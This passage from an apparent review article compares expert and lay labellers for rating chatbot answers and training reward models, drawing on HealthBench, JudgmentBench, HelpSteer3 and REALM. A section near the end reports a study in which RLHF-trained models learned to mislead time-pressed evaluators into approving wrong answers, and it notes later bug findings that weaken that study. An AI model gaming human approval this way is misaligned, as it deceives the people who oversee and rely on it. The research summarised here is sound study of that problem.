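The general readers were not necessarily wrong, since a judgment about fiction can't be checked against a correct answer as a drug dose can, and general readers buy most novels. The trained writers' preference also changed when the researchers trained a model further on an author's complete works. Both groups then preferred the AI excerpts, with predicted shares of 58% for trained writers and 70% for general readers. The further training had removed clichés and other common features of machine prose. A detection program flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts as AI-written but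 only 3% of those from the further-trained model. Part of the trained writers' expertise therefore seems to have been noticing those features, which a publisher might care about more than a casual reader would.

### Rating medical answers

Medicine has clearer right and wrong answers. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, took 30 questions that people had posted on a Reddit forum for medical advice and had three chatbots answer each one. Five licensed physicians and ten lay people rated all 90 answers on scales from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written them. The groups rated different qualities, so this is not a comparison of two verdicts on one question. The average ratings were:

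| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Physicians: potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Lay people: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Lay people: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Lay people: clear steps to take | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |

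Physicians rated the best model more than half a point higher for accuracy than the worst, but lay people trusted all three almost equally. Lay people also found the most accurate model the hardest to understand. The answers from that model that physicians rated as more accurate tended to be harder for lay people to follow (a correlation of −0.37), and accuracy had almost no relation to trust (0.03). For Gemini, however, accuracy and trust rose together (0.47).

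Afolabi and colleagues conclude that lay ratings barely separated the models, which is true of the ratings for trust but not of those for clear steps to take. The ratings for clear steps differed by 0.71 between models, more than the physicians' ratings for accuracy did, and put the models in the same order. Lay people may therefore have noticed something that correlated with medical quality, even though they could not check the medical content.

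The experiment is small, and its lay participants were about 25 years old on average, so it provides little evidence about older patients. The paper reports 45 correlations within models, each based on 30 questions, and about two of them would look significant by chance. The test would have been better if both groups had answered the same question, such as which of two answers could hurt the patient.

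### Science questions with an answer key

In all the experiments so far, the experts' opinion was the standard. GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions that Rein and colleagues published in 2023, has an answer key instead. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the questions. Other people who had or were working towards a doctorate in the same field answered 65% of them correctly. Skilled non-experts answered 34% correctly, although they could search the web freely and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Random guessing among the four options would give about 25%.

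So time and an internet connection did not make up for the missing training. Laziness does not easily explain this result, though it could explain mistakes by crowd workers who label hundreds of conversations for small payments. The experts also made many mistakes, and their score was only 74% even after discounting the clear ones they later recognised.

GPQA was designed to be hard for non-experts, and it paid question writers extra when experts got a question right and when non-experts got it wrong. The result shows that such questions exist in science, but not that they are common among the questions people ask chatbots. Answering a question is also a different task from judging an answer. A chatbot's explanation might give a non-expert something to check, or it might make the wrong option sound right.

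None of these experiments focuses on law or software, where the gap between expert and lay judgment could be different. A lay person can find some faults in a program by running a test, but may not see a problem with a contract clause until a court interprets it.

### Where lay judgment is enough

Kumar and colleagues' own table contains some of the best evidence for crowd workers. On four of the 21 questions, the crowd agreed with the median of three expert ratings at least as well as pairs of experts typically agreed with each other. Those questions asked whether a reply was easy to understand, was on topic, expressed warmth and conveyed an understanding of the person's feelings. For warmth, the crowd's kappa was 0.70 and the typical expert pair's was 0.53. The comparison slightly favors the crowd, because the median is more stable than a single expert's rating. Still, these results give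 little sign that judging tone and clarity requires a specialist.

Two of those four questions come from the Reddit collection, the only one whose workers are known to have had substantial training. Its eight Upwork workers trained for up to an hour, with feedback on 100 practice labels. Their average kappa with the experts was 0.53, compared with 0.23 to 0.35 for the crowds in the other three collections. Kumar and colleagues argue that training does not close the gap, and these workers fell well short of the experts on whether a reply explored the person's feelings (0.51 against 0.76). The overall pattern still suggests that training helped, but the evidence is weak because the collections also differ in their conversations and scales. An experiment in which trained and untrained workers labeled the same conversations would settle the question.

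Even after training, the workers rated replies more generously than the experts did. They saw a strong understanding of the writer's feelings in half of the replies, while the experts saw it in a fifth. The workers ranked the replies in much the same order as the experts but set a much lower bar for "strong".

Most of the lay people in these experiments had little or no preparation. Szymanski and colleagues asked theirs which response was better overall, and the novel readers had no lessons in style. The gap between experts and lay people is therefore partly due to the lay people's lack of training, and a developer who can write good instructions should expect a smaller gap.

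Lay labels are also sometimes closer to what the developer wants to know. In one of Kumar and colleagues' collections, the people who had asked for support also rated the replies they received. The crowd's ratings were closer to theirs than the experts' were on six of nine questions, with a median kappa of 0.33 for the crowd and 0.11 for the experts. A developer who wanted to predict how a reply would make someone feel would therefore have done better with the crowd's labels. Kumar and colleagues caution that recipients and crowd workers may both have rated generously out of politeness, which would make them look more alike than they are. Even so, an expert's view of good support differs from a recipient's experience of it, and a single label can represent only one of them.

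Clear rule violations are probably the easiest thing for lay labellers to judge, although none of these experiments tests this directly. If a rule says an answer must stay under 200 words or must not contain insults, the labeller has both the rule and the answer on the screen. Mistakes will mostly come from inattention, and a second or third labeller can catch them.

### A test for a new task

Labelling tasks differ in whether a careful outsider could reach the right answer from written instructions and sources. An outsider clearly could when checking the word limit, but not when answering the hardest GPQA questions, on which outsiders with access to the whole web did little better than guessing. Judging emotional support falls between the two, because an outsider can recognise warmth but may need examples to see why a friendly remark is dismissive.

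The nurse's question about an antibiotic dose also falls in between. If the instructions include the right dosing table and explain how to use it, an outsider can check the number. But they would be much less likely to notice that another of the patient's medicines makes the antibiotic unsafe, unless the instructions mention it. Crowd workers may therefore be able to judge answers to routine dosing questions, but not to questions about complicated patients.

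A developer can run a small trial to find out whether outsiders can label as well as experts. Experts label perhaps a hundred answers, and outsiders label the same ones with the instructions, the sources and enough time to use them. The sample should include answers that read well but are wrong, because a random sample may contain too few to reveal a mistake the outsiders share. If the outsiders' errors go in both directions, adding labellers will help. If the errors mostly go in one direction, the developer should improve the instructions, try again with new answers, and use experts for whatever the outsiders still get wrong. At least two experts should label each answer separately, because if they can't agree on the right label, there may not be one for outsiders to match.

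## Experiments on how far experts agree with each other

Developers who hire experts usually hope to get one right label for each answer, which is reasonable only if experts working separately tend to give the same label. In HealthBench, a medical test from OpenAI, physicians mark whether a chatbot's answer meets a written criterion, for instance on emergency referrals. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these marks from 186 physicians. Nearly every case had only two physicians, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Since physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, two of them would agree on about 65% of cases by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore roughly 0.36.

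### Attorneys judge the same work in two ways

Legal work has few answer keys, and a strong brief can lose because the facts are bad, so *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) built differences in quality into the answers themselves. It used 30 tasks from Harvey, a legal AI company, such as rewriting an indemnification clause in the client's favour. The researchers prompted Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, to write answers that were excellent, good or intermediate on six qualities at once, including analytical depth, precision and completeness. They generated 50 versions of each answer at each level.

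Fifty-one attorneys with a median of ten years' experience judged the answers. Eleven worked at two large US law firms, and the other 40 came through Snorkel AI, a data company. For each task, an attorney received three answers, one from each level, and either scored them against a rubric that legal experts had written or compared them in pairs. The attorneys alternated between the two methods from task to task, producing 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preference labels.

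Yang and colleagues pooled the judgments on each task into a ranking of the three levels and checked it against the intended order. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which for three items without ties is

ρ = 1 − (sum of squared differences in rank) / 4

A perfect match gives 1, a swap of two neighbouring levels gives 0.5, and a complete reversal gives −1. The average over the 30 tasks was 0.908 for preferences and 0.150 for rubrics.

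Single judgments did much worse. A single comparison favoured the higher-level answer 66.9% of the time, and two rubric scores from the same attorney did so 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%. The median time was 1.92 minutes for a comparison and 4.73 minutes for a rubric score.

### How 66.9% becomes 0.908

Each pair of levels on each task received about 17 comparisons. If 17 attorneys are each right 66.9% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority is right about 93% of the time. The pooled preferences came close, with 82 of the 90 pairs of levels (91%) in the intended order. They put excellent above intermediate on 29 of the 30 tasks, good above intermediate on 28, and excellent above good on 25. Most tasks had a perfect ranking, and most of the others had only one swap. For the rubric scores, the same calculation starts from 54.2% and gives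 a majority that is right about 64% of the time. The pooled scores did slightly worse, with 51 of the 90 pairs (57%) in the intended order.

Two attorneys judging the same pair of levels agreed only 55.3% of the time, close to the 56% expected from independent judges who are each correct 66.9% of the time (0.669² + 0.331² ≈ 56%). The pooled verdict still nearly always matched the intended order, so a developer who looked only at the agreement rate might have thrown away useful labels.

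However, the design of the experiment helped keep the errors independent. With 50 versions of each answer, two attorneys almost never compared the same two texts, so a persuasive mistake in one version could mislead only the few people who saw it. If a developer showed 17 attorneys the same two answers, all of them would see the mistake and more of them would probably make the same error. The 0.908 is good evidence that a panel can tell which of two prompts tends to produce better answers, but weaker evidence that it would label any particular pair correctly.

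### When a prompt defines quality

The researchers labeled each answer by the quality level they had prompted the model to produce. Defining quality by rubric scores or by preferences would have made the comparison between those two methods circular. An attorney with over 30 years of experience reviewed the approach and found the differences between answers realistic. But prompting for excellence also made answers longer. The longer answer was the higher-level one in 99.3% of pairs, so always choosing the longer answer would have beaten the attorneys by more than 30 percentage points.

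Twelve of the attorneys later judged 300 of their earlier pairs again, after the researchers had replaced the lower-level answer in each pair with a new one that was longer than the excellent answer. The share of comparisons that favoured the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, and nothing else about the answers changed, the effect of length is half of that drop, or 13.3 points. Length was then associated with about two thirds of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance, and other differences with the remaining 7 points. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of 6% to 57% for the share not associated with length. The length effect is not necessarily a bias, because a longer legal answer may be better if it covers exceptions that a short one leaves out.

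The results by experience are hard to interpret for the same reason. Attorneys with three years of experience or less matched the intended order in 74.6% of comparisons, compared with 55.7% for those with 20 years or more. These groups had three and seven members respectively, so the gap could be due to chance. If it is real, the senior attorneys may have judged less carefully or been less swayed by length.

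### Rubrics or preferences

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the low score for rubrics may be partly due to flaws in these particular rubrics. When they compared two answers from different levels on a single criterion, the answers received the same points about three quarters of the time. If the criterion is whether an answer mentions a filing deadline, a brief mention and a thorough discussion can both earn the point. An attorney stating a preference between the two answers can reward the thorough discussion, but can also reward padding.

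*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) suggests that comparing two answers is not always more consistent than scoring them one at a time. In the study, 33 computer science students labeled 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's 2022 data, once by choosing between the two answers and once by scoring each answer from 1 to 5. The weighted kappa was 0.43 for the preferences and 0.48 for the scores. A student's choice matched that student's own scores only 60% of the time. The students were not experts and gave overall scores without a detailed rubric, so this doesn't contradict the result from the attorneys.

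The better format depends on what the developer needs to know. Preferences are quick to collect and suit ranking whole answers. But a preference for one contract summary over another doesn't show whether the attorney objected to a missed clause or to the tone. A rubric records the reason, and an LLM judge can then apply the same rubric to other answers. Yang and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by giving attorneys a rubric to guide them as they compare answers.

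The attorneys spent about 242 hours on the work, which the paper values at roughly $48,500, counting law firm time at $1,000 an hour and Snorkel AI's labellers at $125. Actual spending was lower because the law firms' attorneys worked pro bono. An earlier web page, Snorkel AI's *JudgmentBench* (2026), gives roughly $242,000, which matches 242 hours at $1,000 each. At $125 an hour and the median speed, one comparison costs about $4 and one rubric score about $10. Having a panel of 17 compare one pair would cost about $68.

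### Trying to copy one expert at a time

If experts differ, a developer could pick one and train a model to judge as that person does. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* with nine experts, three from language technology research and six from the IT industry. The experts had scored patent-based business proposals on six qualities, including technical validity, market size and innovativeness. The researchers then tried to make a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, reproduce each expert's scores. "Alignment" here means matching one person's scores, so the study measures differences between experts only indirectly.

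The model matched some experts' scores much more often than others'. With no information about the expert, it gave exactly the same score as one expert 34% of the time and as another only 2%. The researchers also tried adding examples to the prompt, training the model further, and editing its weights directly. Even with the best method for each expert, accuracy ranged from 23% to 46%.

Lin and colleagues also asked the experts to write down their criteria. Compared with using only the expert's professional background, adding these criteria to the editing method raised accuracy for one expert, left it unchanged for another and lowered it for the other seven, by as much as 13 points. The researchers suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they can't put into words. The experts also wrote their criteria after scoring, so some may have described a tidier process than the one they followed.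 A third possibility is that this editing technique, tested on one small model, made poor use of the longer text.

About three months after first scoring a set of proposals, some experts scored them again. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 37.5% went up by one point and 25% went down by one. These shares are all multiples of an eighth, so they could come from as few as eight scores. If the instability is real, it limits how accurate a model can appear, because no model can match both an expert's old and new scores when they differ.

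### Psychiatrists and the safety of chatbots

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot answers to invented messages about suicidal thoughts, psychosis, eating disorders and other problems. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes practising with the rubric and discussing their differences. They then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it.

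The experts' agreement was poor on all eight factors. The study measured it with an intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the answers. The correlation ranged from 0.087 for boundaries (how clear the answer was about the chatbot's limits) to 0.295 for active listening, and researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor. The measure can exaggerate disagreement when the answers are all of similar quality, because there is little real variation to detect. That may have happened on the two harm factors, where one psychiatrist's average scores were above 4.7 out of 5.

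It doesn't explain the result for boundaries, on which one psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague gave a 4. In an interview, the stricter psychiatrist said that an answer earned a high score only if it explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. The colleague was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Both understood the question but disagreed about what a chatbot should do for its users.

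Some of the paper's other conclusions are less well supported. It emphasises that disagreement was highest on suicide and self-harm, but its figures show slightly more disagreement on answers about hallucinations. The differences between topics were also small, with ratings deviating from their average by 0.60 points on answers about suicidal thoughts and by 0.46 on those about ADHD. The paper treats the strictest psychiatrist's scores as reflecting one consistent philosophy, but it describes the scale inconsistently, with a 5 as the best score on every factor in one place and a sign of more harm in another.

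Clinicians agreed far more closely in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026). Six clinicians used a test called VERA-MH to rate 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians rating each conversation. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77, compared with the psychiatrists' overall alpha of 0.147. All three clinicians gave the same rating in 74.7% of cases. The six clinicians all worked for Spring Health, the mental-health company that built the test, so they may have been more alike than clinicians in general.

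### Three causes of disagreement

The right remedy for disagreement depends on whether it comes from carelessness, unclear instructions or a real professional dispute.

Careless experts contradict themselves, and a developer can catch them by including repeated answers and answers with known faults, and by checking for labels that arrive implausibly fast. Removing a few bad labellers may not help much, though. When Borgohain and Mariathas dropped the votes of seven outlying physicians, disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Leaving out any one attorney in JudgmentBench barely changed the 66.9% either. Removing individuals would not fix small lapses made by everyone, which could be common. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined borderline breast biopsies repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. No HealthBench physician judged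 the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement in HealthBench comes from physicians being inconsistent with themselves.

Unclear instructions and missing facts can lead careful experts to answer different questions. Asked about an antibiotic dose for a patient with failing kidneys, one pharmacist may assume that the patient is on dialysis and another that they are not. HealthBench shows this effect on a large scale. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the prompt lacked context or was ambiguous, and on 13.2% of cases with no such uncertainty. They disagreed on only 13.4% of cases where medicine had no settled answer, perhaps because they could easily agree that a good answer should admit the uncertainty. However, these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most disagreement would remain even if every vague prompt were fixed.

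Better guidelines can help, and so can adjudication, where experts discuss a case and settle on one label. VERA-MH is an encouraging example. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) describes an early round in which 15 clinicians gave inconsistent ratings. The team then revised the rubric and planned more training. By the time of the 0.77 result, the rating form had 30 items with definitions or guidance, and the researchers checked agreement after every 30 conversations. A later paper, *VERA-MH* (2026), credits narrower questions and a step-by-step rubric with helping clinicians and LLM judges to agree. The early round used different conversations and different clinicians, so it is impossible to say how much of the improvement came from the rubric.

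In a professional dispute, experts still disagree after they have understood the question and checked their work. One expert tends to score higher than the other across many answers, as happened with the two psychiatrists on boundaries. Averaging their 4 and 2 gives a 3, a score neither of them thinks is right. Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication would help, because one psychiatrist would have to give up a defensible position. The third psychiatrist told the researchers, "There's no blood test for a good response." What the psychiatrists said in interviews should be treated with some caution, because Lin and colleagues' experts also gave sensible accounts of their criteria, and those accounts did little to predict their scores.

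Jafari and colleagues recommend keeping experts' differing views rather than averaging them. Experts would state their approach before they start labelling, and the developer would store that approach with each label. Wide disagreement could then trigger a human review or make the chatbot respond more cautiously. A crisis line could give more weight to psychiatrists who share its approach. A general chatbot still has to give each user one answer, so someone must eventually choose between the views, but the choice would no longer be hidden in an average.

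Guidelines can also settle a dispute by fixing the answer in advance. VERA-MH's rubric classifies a failure to tell users that they are talking to an AI as "suboptimal" with low potential for harm, which is close to the point that the psychiatrists disagreed about. Clinicians who follow that rule will agree more often, but their agreement shows only that they applied the rule consistently, not whether the rule is right.

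A developer can separate the three causes of disagreement by ruling out the easiest to fix first. The developer has experts label some answers twice to measure how often they contradict themselves. Next, the experts explain their differences, the developer rewrites the instructions, and everyone labels a fresh set of answers. If the same people still differ in the same direction, the disagreement is probably real.

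### Whether disagreement makes experts no better than a crowd

Experts who disagree this much can still be worth paying more than crowd workers, because agreement doesn't measure accuracy. The specialists who answered GPQA's four-option science questions were right 65% of the time. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, two of them would choose the same answer on only about 46% of questions. The skilled non-experts were right 34% of the time, but if they had all made the same mistakes, they would have agreed perfectly and ranked above the specialists on agreement alone.

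Pooling the attorneys' judgments in JudgmentBench largely cancelled out their mistakes, but pooling would help less with labellers who share a bias, like the crowd workers who rated emotional support more generously than the experts did. Experts can share errors too, so a panel from one school or employer may be less reliable than its agreement suggests.

Experts also seem to disagree most where the choice is close. In HealthBench, physicians mostly agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on borderline ones. The method produces part of this pattern, because Borgohain and Mariathas used the same votes to measure both an answer's quality and the disagreement about it. When they left out the vote in question, the pattern was weaker but still present. A developer who mainly wants to exclude dangerous answers may therefore get more consistent labels than the overall disagreement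 rate implies.

The objection is still partly right, because none of the studies of attorneys, physicians or psychiatrists included a lay group, so they can't show that experts did better than a crowd would have. A single expert's label is also weak evidence on a close question, and a developer who can afford only one label per item should not treat it as the truth. Professional training is less decisive when the dispute is about values. A psychiatrist is better placed than most people to judge whether a reply could deepen a delusion, but the people who use a chatbot should have some say in whether it keeps reminding them that it is an AI.

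## Training experiments that vary who supplied the labels

Rating experiments can show that experts and crowd workers give different labels, but not whether the difference affects the trained model. A reward model can average out careless errors but not mistakes that many labelers share, so a developer who pays for experts might get a better chatbot or much the same one. To find out, researchers have to train models on labels from different people and compare the results.

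### Specialists recruited by subject

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset of 40,476 comparisons that NVIDIA collected from more than 6,400 labellers. Labellers needed a relevant degree to judge science prompts, work experience in software engineering to judge code, and fluency in the language to judge prompts in 13 languages other than English. Another group, with no such requirement, judged general prompts. Three to five people rated each pair of answers from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better) and explained their choice in a sentence or two. They could search the web but not use a language model.

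Labellers had instructions to skip any request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. The dataset therefore has no questions like the nurse's one about dosing, and its specialists worked mainly in fields where mistakes are less dangerous.

The labellers' weighted kappa was 0.890, far above what physicians, attorneys or psychiatrists achieved in the agreement studies. But the researchers calculated it after removing much of the disagreement. For each pair of answers, they kept only the three scores closest to each other, and they dropped the pair if those three spanned more than two points. If five people give scores of −2, −1, +1, +2 and +3, the procedure keeps the last three and records a clear preference for the second answer, although two of the five preferred the first. If only those two noticed a wrong formula, the reward model is trained without their objection. The kappa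 is also weak evidence of expertise, since the general labellers scored 0.896 and the science graduates 0.894.

Wang and colleagues then trained reward models on different parts of the data, always starting from the same 70-billion-parameter language model. They tested the reward models on RM-Bench, where some wrong answers differ from the right one by as little as a single word, and on JudgeBench, where the task is to identify the correct answer to hard questions about general knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding.

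| Training data | Requirement for labellers | Comparisons | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | none by subject | 18,638 | 77.1% | 69.7% |
| Science | relevant degree | 4,918 | 78.4% | 68.9% |
| Code | software work experience | 8,857 | 73.5% | 72.0% |
| Other languages | fluency | 8,063 | 82.4% | 69.4% |
| General, science and code | mixed | 32,413 | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| HelpSteer2 (NVIDIA's earlier data) | none by subject | 9,125 | 77.3% | 68.6% |

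The paper's headline gain of about 10 points is the difference between the best of these scores and earlier published scores, which came from reward models built on other language models. When the starting model is the same, the gain over HelpSteer2 is about 5 points on each test, but no single reward model achieves both gains.

It is also unclear how much of the 5 points comes from expertise, because HelpSteer3 has over four times as many comparisons as HelpSteer2, and its conversations are longer and cover more subjects. The science and general labels are the fairest to compare, because both groups of annotators worked for the same supplier on prompts from the same collection. The reward model trained on science labels scored 1.3 points higher on RM-Bench and 0.8 points lower on JudgeBench, a difference of about three of JudgeBench's 350 questions. It had about a quarter as many comparisons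 to learn from, so each science label may have helped more. But the prompts were on different topics, and the researchers did not train a reward model on an equally small set of general labels.

The software engineers' labels produced the lowest RM-Bench score, and did worse than the science labels even on that test's coding questions (65.5% against 68.5%). Wang and colleagues suggest this is because they asked the engineers to reward good style and helpful comments as well as correct code, while the tests count only correctness. The low score therefore may not mean that the engineers were worse at judging whether code was correct.

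The reward model with the best RM-Bench score was trained on data from labellers whose only special qualification was knowing a particular language. Answer length affected its choices much less than those of the model trained on the English data. Both models chose correctly about 85% of the time when both answers were short, but when the wrong answer was the longer one, accuracy fell to 78% for the first model and 60% for the English one. The attorneys in JudgmentBench also seemed to favour longer answers, so a professional qualification may not protect against this error.

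The order changed again when Wang and colleagues used the reward models to train a chatbot. Before this training, the chatbot scored 62.4 on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts graded by an LLM rather than by experts. Its score rose to 87.0 with the English reward model and 80.7 with NVIDIA's older one, but only to 69.8 with the reward model that had done best on RM-Bench. A better score on a reward-model test therefore doesn't guarantee a better chatbot.

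Working outside NVIDIA, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on each of dozens of public datasets, all by the same method, and averaged each model's scores over seven tests in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. The model trained on HelpSteer3 scored 68.2 and the one trained on HelpSteer2 scored 63.6, which supports NVIDIA's claim to have improved its data. But the model trained on a version of UltraFeedback, which has labels from GPT-4 instead of people, scored 68.8. A developer can therefore match HelpSteer3's result on these tests without hiring specialists, but the datasets differ in size and prompts, so the scores don't show that GPT-4 labels as well as a specialist.

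### Human labels as a guide for machines

Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI collected 40 million existing preference pairs, many with unreliable labels, and used a small number of human judgments to decide which labels to trust.

The researchers first had language models describe each pair of answers, including its topic, how objective the choice was, and what a good answer would need. Human labellers corrected these descriptions for a small set of pairs and decided which answer was better. The researchers then trained a reward model on machine-labelled pairs and tested it on the human-labelled ones. For each pair it got wrong, they looked for eight similar pairs in the larger collection. For each pair it got right but was unsure about, they looked for fewer, for example two if it was 75% confident. Several language models then labelled these new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in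 the prompt as examples. The researchers repeated this eight times to keep the labelling effort on pairs that were difficult for the reward model.

The remaining tens of millions of pairs had no human review. The researchers trained a second reward model only on human-verified labels and used it, along with the first reward model and the language models, to filter these pairs, which left 26 million. An eight-billion-parameter reward model trained on them averaged 85.8 on the seven tests, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which was almost nine times as large.

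People checked fewer than 500,000 pairs, possibly closer to 100,000, since the team produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. In an experiment on the first round, filtering new data with language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs brought almost no improvement.

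These results are good evidence for human checking, but weaker evidence for expertise. The team had fewer than 20 labellers, including some of the paper's authors, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the labellers were not experts in every kind of maths or coding problem. They describe language models with tools as the only practical option for questions beyond the team's knowledge when a project doesn't pay for experts.

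Another of their experiments shows how much the labellers' working conditions mattered. The same people labelled three sets of pairs with a similar mix of topics, and the researchers used each set to improve a reward model that started at 71.0:

| What the labellers had | Score after training | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and both answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also a description of what a good answer needs | 72.1 | 1.1 |
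| Also search engines, language models and detailed rules | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Beforehand, reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the choice of pairs could easily explain the gain of 0.4, but the gain of 3.2 is too large for that. The labellers were the same throughout, so their knowledge can't explain the difference. The experiment can't show whether specialists would have gained as much from the same tools, or needed them less.

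### A few hundred expert labels against 100,000

*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, an August 2025 Google Research post by Markus Krause and Nancy Chang, reports one of the largest advantages for expert labels. The task was to recognise unsafe advertisements, such as clickbait. It has a fixed set of answers, so it is simpler than comparing two long chatbot replies.

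Fewer than 1% of ads are clickbait, so 400 ads picked at random would contain fewer than four examples on average. Google therefore chose which ads to send to experts in several steps:

1. A language model that has only a written definition labels a large number of ads as clickbait or harmless.
2. A program groups similar ads together, separately for each label. Where a clickbait group overlaps with a harmless one, the model is probably confused.
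3. Within each overlap, the program finds pairs of ads that are very similar but have opposite labels. Experts judge both. If there are too many pairs, those that cover more of the variety among the ads go first.
4. Some of the experts' labels train the model further, and the rest test it. The improved model then labels the ads again, and the process repeats until it agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other, or stops improving.

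The researchers tried this on two small Gemini models and two tasks, one harder than the other. They trained each model on roughly 250 to 450 expert-labelled examples and, separately, on about 100,000 crowd labels per task. The larger model's kappa with the experts was 55% to 65% higher after training on the expert labels. The smaller model did about equally well with either set, though the expert set was hundreds of times smaller.

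In Krause and Chang's experience, expert labels reliably beat crowd labels only when pairs of experts reached a kappa above 0.8. Their own experts averaged 0.81 on the easier task and 0.78 on the harder one, so the threshold is a rule of thumb, but a demanding one. The physicians who graded HealthBench answers reached about 0.36, and a few hundred labels with that much disagreement might not beat a large crowd dataset.

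The experiment also varied the ads, not just the labellers. The expert set consisted of difficult cases and was about 40% unsafe ads, while the crowd set was about 95% harmless ones. Part of the gain must come from choosing useful examples, which crowd workers could have labelled too. Their labels would probably have been worse, since their kappa with the experts was only 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one. But without a model trained on crowd labels for the same few hundred ads, the effect of the experts can't be separated from the effect of the selection method. The test also favoured the expert-trained models somewhat, because its labels came from the same experts and selection process as their training data.

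### Learning whom to trust during training

A developer with labels from many people may not know which people are reliable. *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) estimates each person's reliability while fine-tuning a language model, which means training it further on labelled examples. Unlike Dawid and Skene's method, which estimates reliability before training and needs several labels per item, REALM can work with one, as long as the data show who gave each label.

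The method gives every labeller an expertise value, β, between 0 and 1. If there are K possible labels, it assumes that

P(this labeller chooses label y) = β × P(model chooses y) + (1 − β) / K

Under this formula, a labeller with high expertise usually agrees with a well-trained model, and one with low expertise mostly guesses. Suppose the model is 90% sure that an ad is clickbait, but a labeller marks it harmless. If that labeller's expertise, β, is 0.9, the formula gives this choice a probability of 14%, and training pushes the model strongly towards the labeller's answer. If β is 0.1, the probability is 46%, and the label has little effect. Training also raises β when a labeller chooses labels that the model rates as more likely than chance, and lowers it when they choose less likely ones.

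Ghiasvand and colleagues tested REALM on three sets of real crowd labels, covering personal attacks on Wikipedia, toxic comments on Wikipedia and the tone of film reviews. It beat every alternative, including majority vote and Dawid-Skene, in all 12 tests, and its average lead over the best alternative was 2.9 percentage points. On multiple-choice questions, some of them biomedical, with simulated labellers, it beat ordinary fine-tuning in 152 of 162 tests, by 5.0 points on average.

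The gains on real data are probably larger than a developer should expect, because the researchers kept only the best and worst labellers from each dataset. The models were also small, with at most 780 million parameters, and none of the tests involved choosing between two chatbot answers.

REALM's formula also cannot represent a labeller who is wrong more often than chance, because even at β = 0 it assumes that the labeller is guessing. One worker in the Wikipedia data agreed with the correct label only 9% of the time on a yes-or-no question. REALM can learn to ignore this worker, whereas the method from Hosseini and colleagues can reverse the worker's labels. That method multiplies the difference in reward between two options by a trust value before predicting the labeller's choice. If the difference is 1, it predicts that a labeller will choose the better option 73% of the time with a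 trust of 1, 50% with a trust of 0 and 27% with a trust of −1.

Hosseini and colleagues tried this on four simulated robot-control tasks. When a minority of labellers consistently preferred the worse behaviour, their method still learned the tasks well, but a standard method that weighted all labellers equally failed. They have not tested their method on language models, but Liu and colleagues found that reversing labels can help there. When they reversed labels among the 14 million pairs they had discarded and added those pairs to the training data, their reward model's average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6. They chose which labels to reverse using reward models trained on human-verified data, so the method did not depend on a reliable majority among the original labellers.

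Neither REALM nor Hosseini and colleagues' method has such an outside reference. Like Dawid-Skene, they can make better use of the experts a developer already has, but not if most of the labellers make the same mistake.

### Approval without correctness

How researchers grade a trained model matters as much as how they train it. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked people to judge answers to reading-comprehension questions and programming problems. The evaluators had three to ten minutes per answer, and the researchers knew which answers were correct. After RLHF, evaluators approved of the models' answers more often, but the answers were no more likely to be correct. Evaluators also accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems.

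If a developer had asked only these evaluators, the training would have looked successful. A model trained on crowd labels could likewise beat one trained on expert labels if crowd workers graded both.

The size of the effect is in doubt, though. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later reviewed the study's code and reported bugs that made the reward unrealistically easy to exploit. After fixing the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. The study is therefore more useful as a warning about how to grade a model than as an estimate of what RLHF normally does. It also didn't compare groups of labellers, and its evaluators were short of time as well as knowledge.

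### The missing experiment

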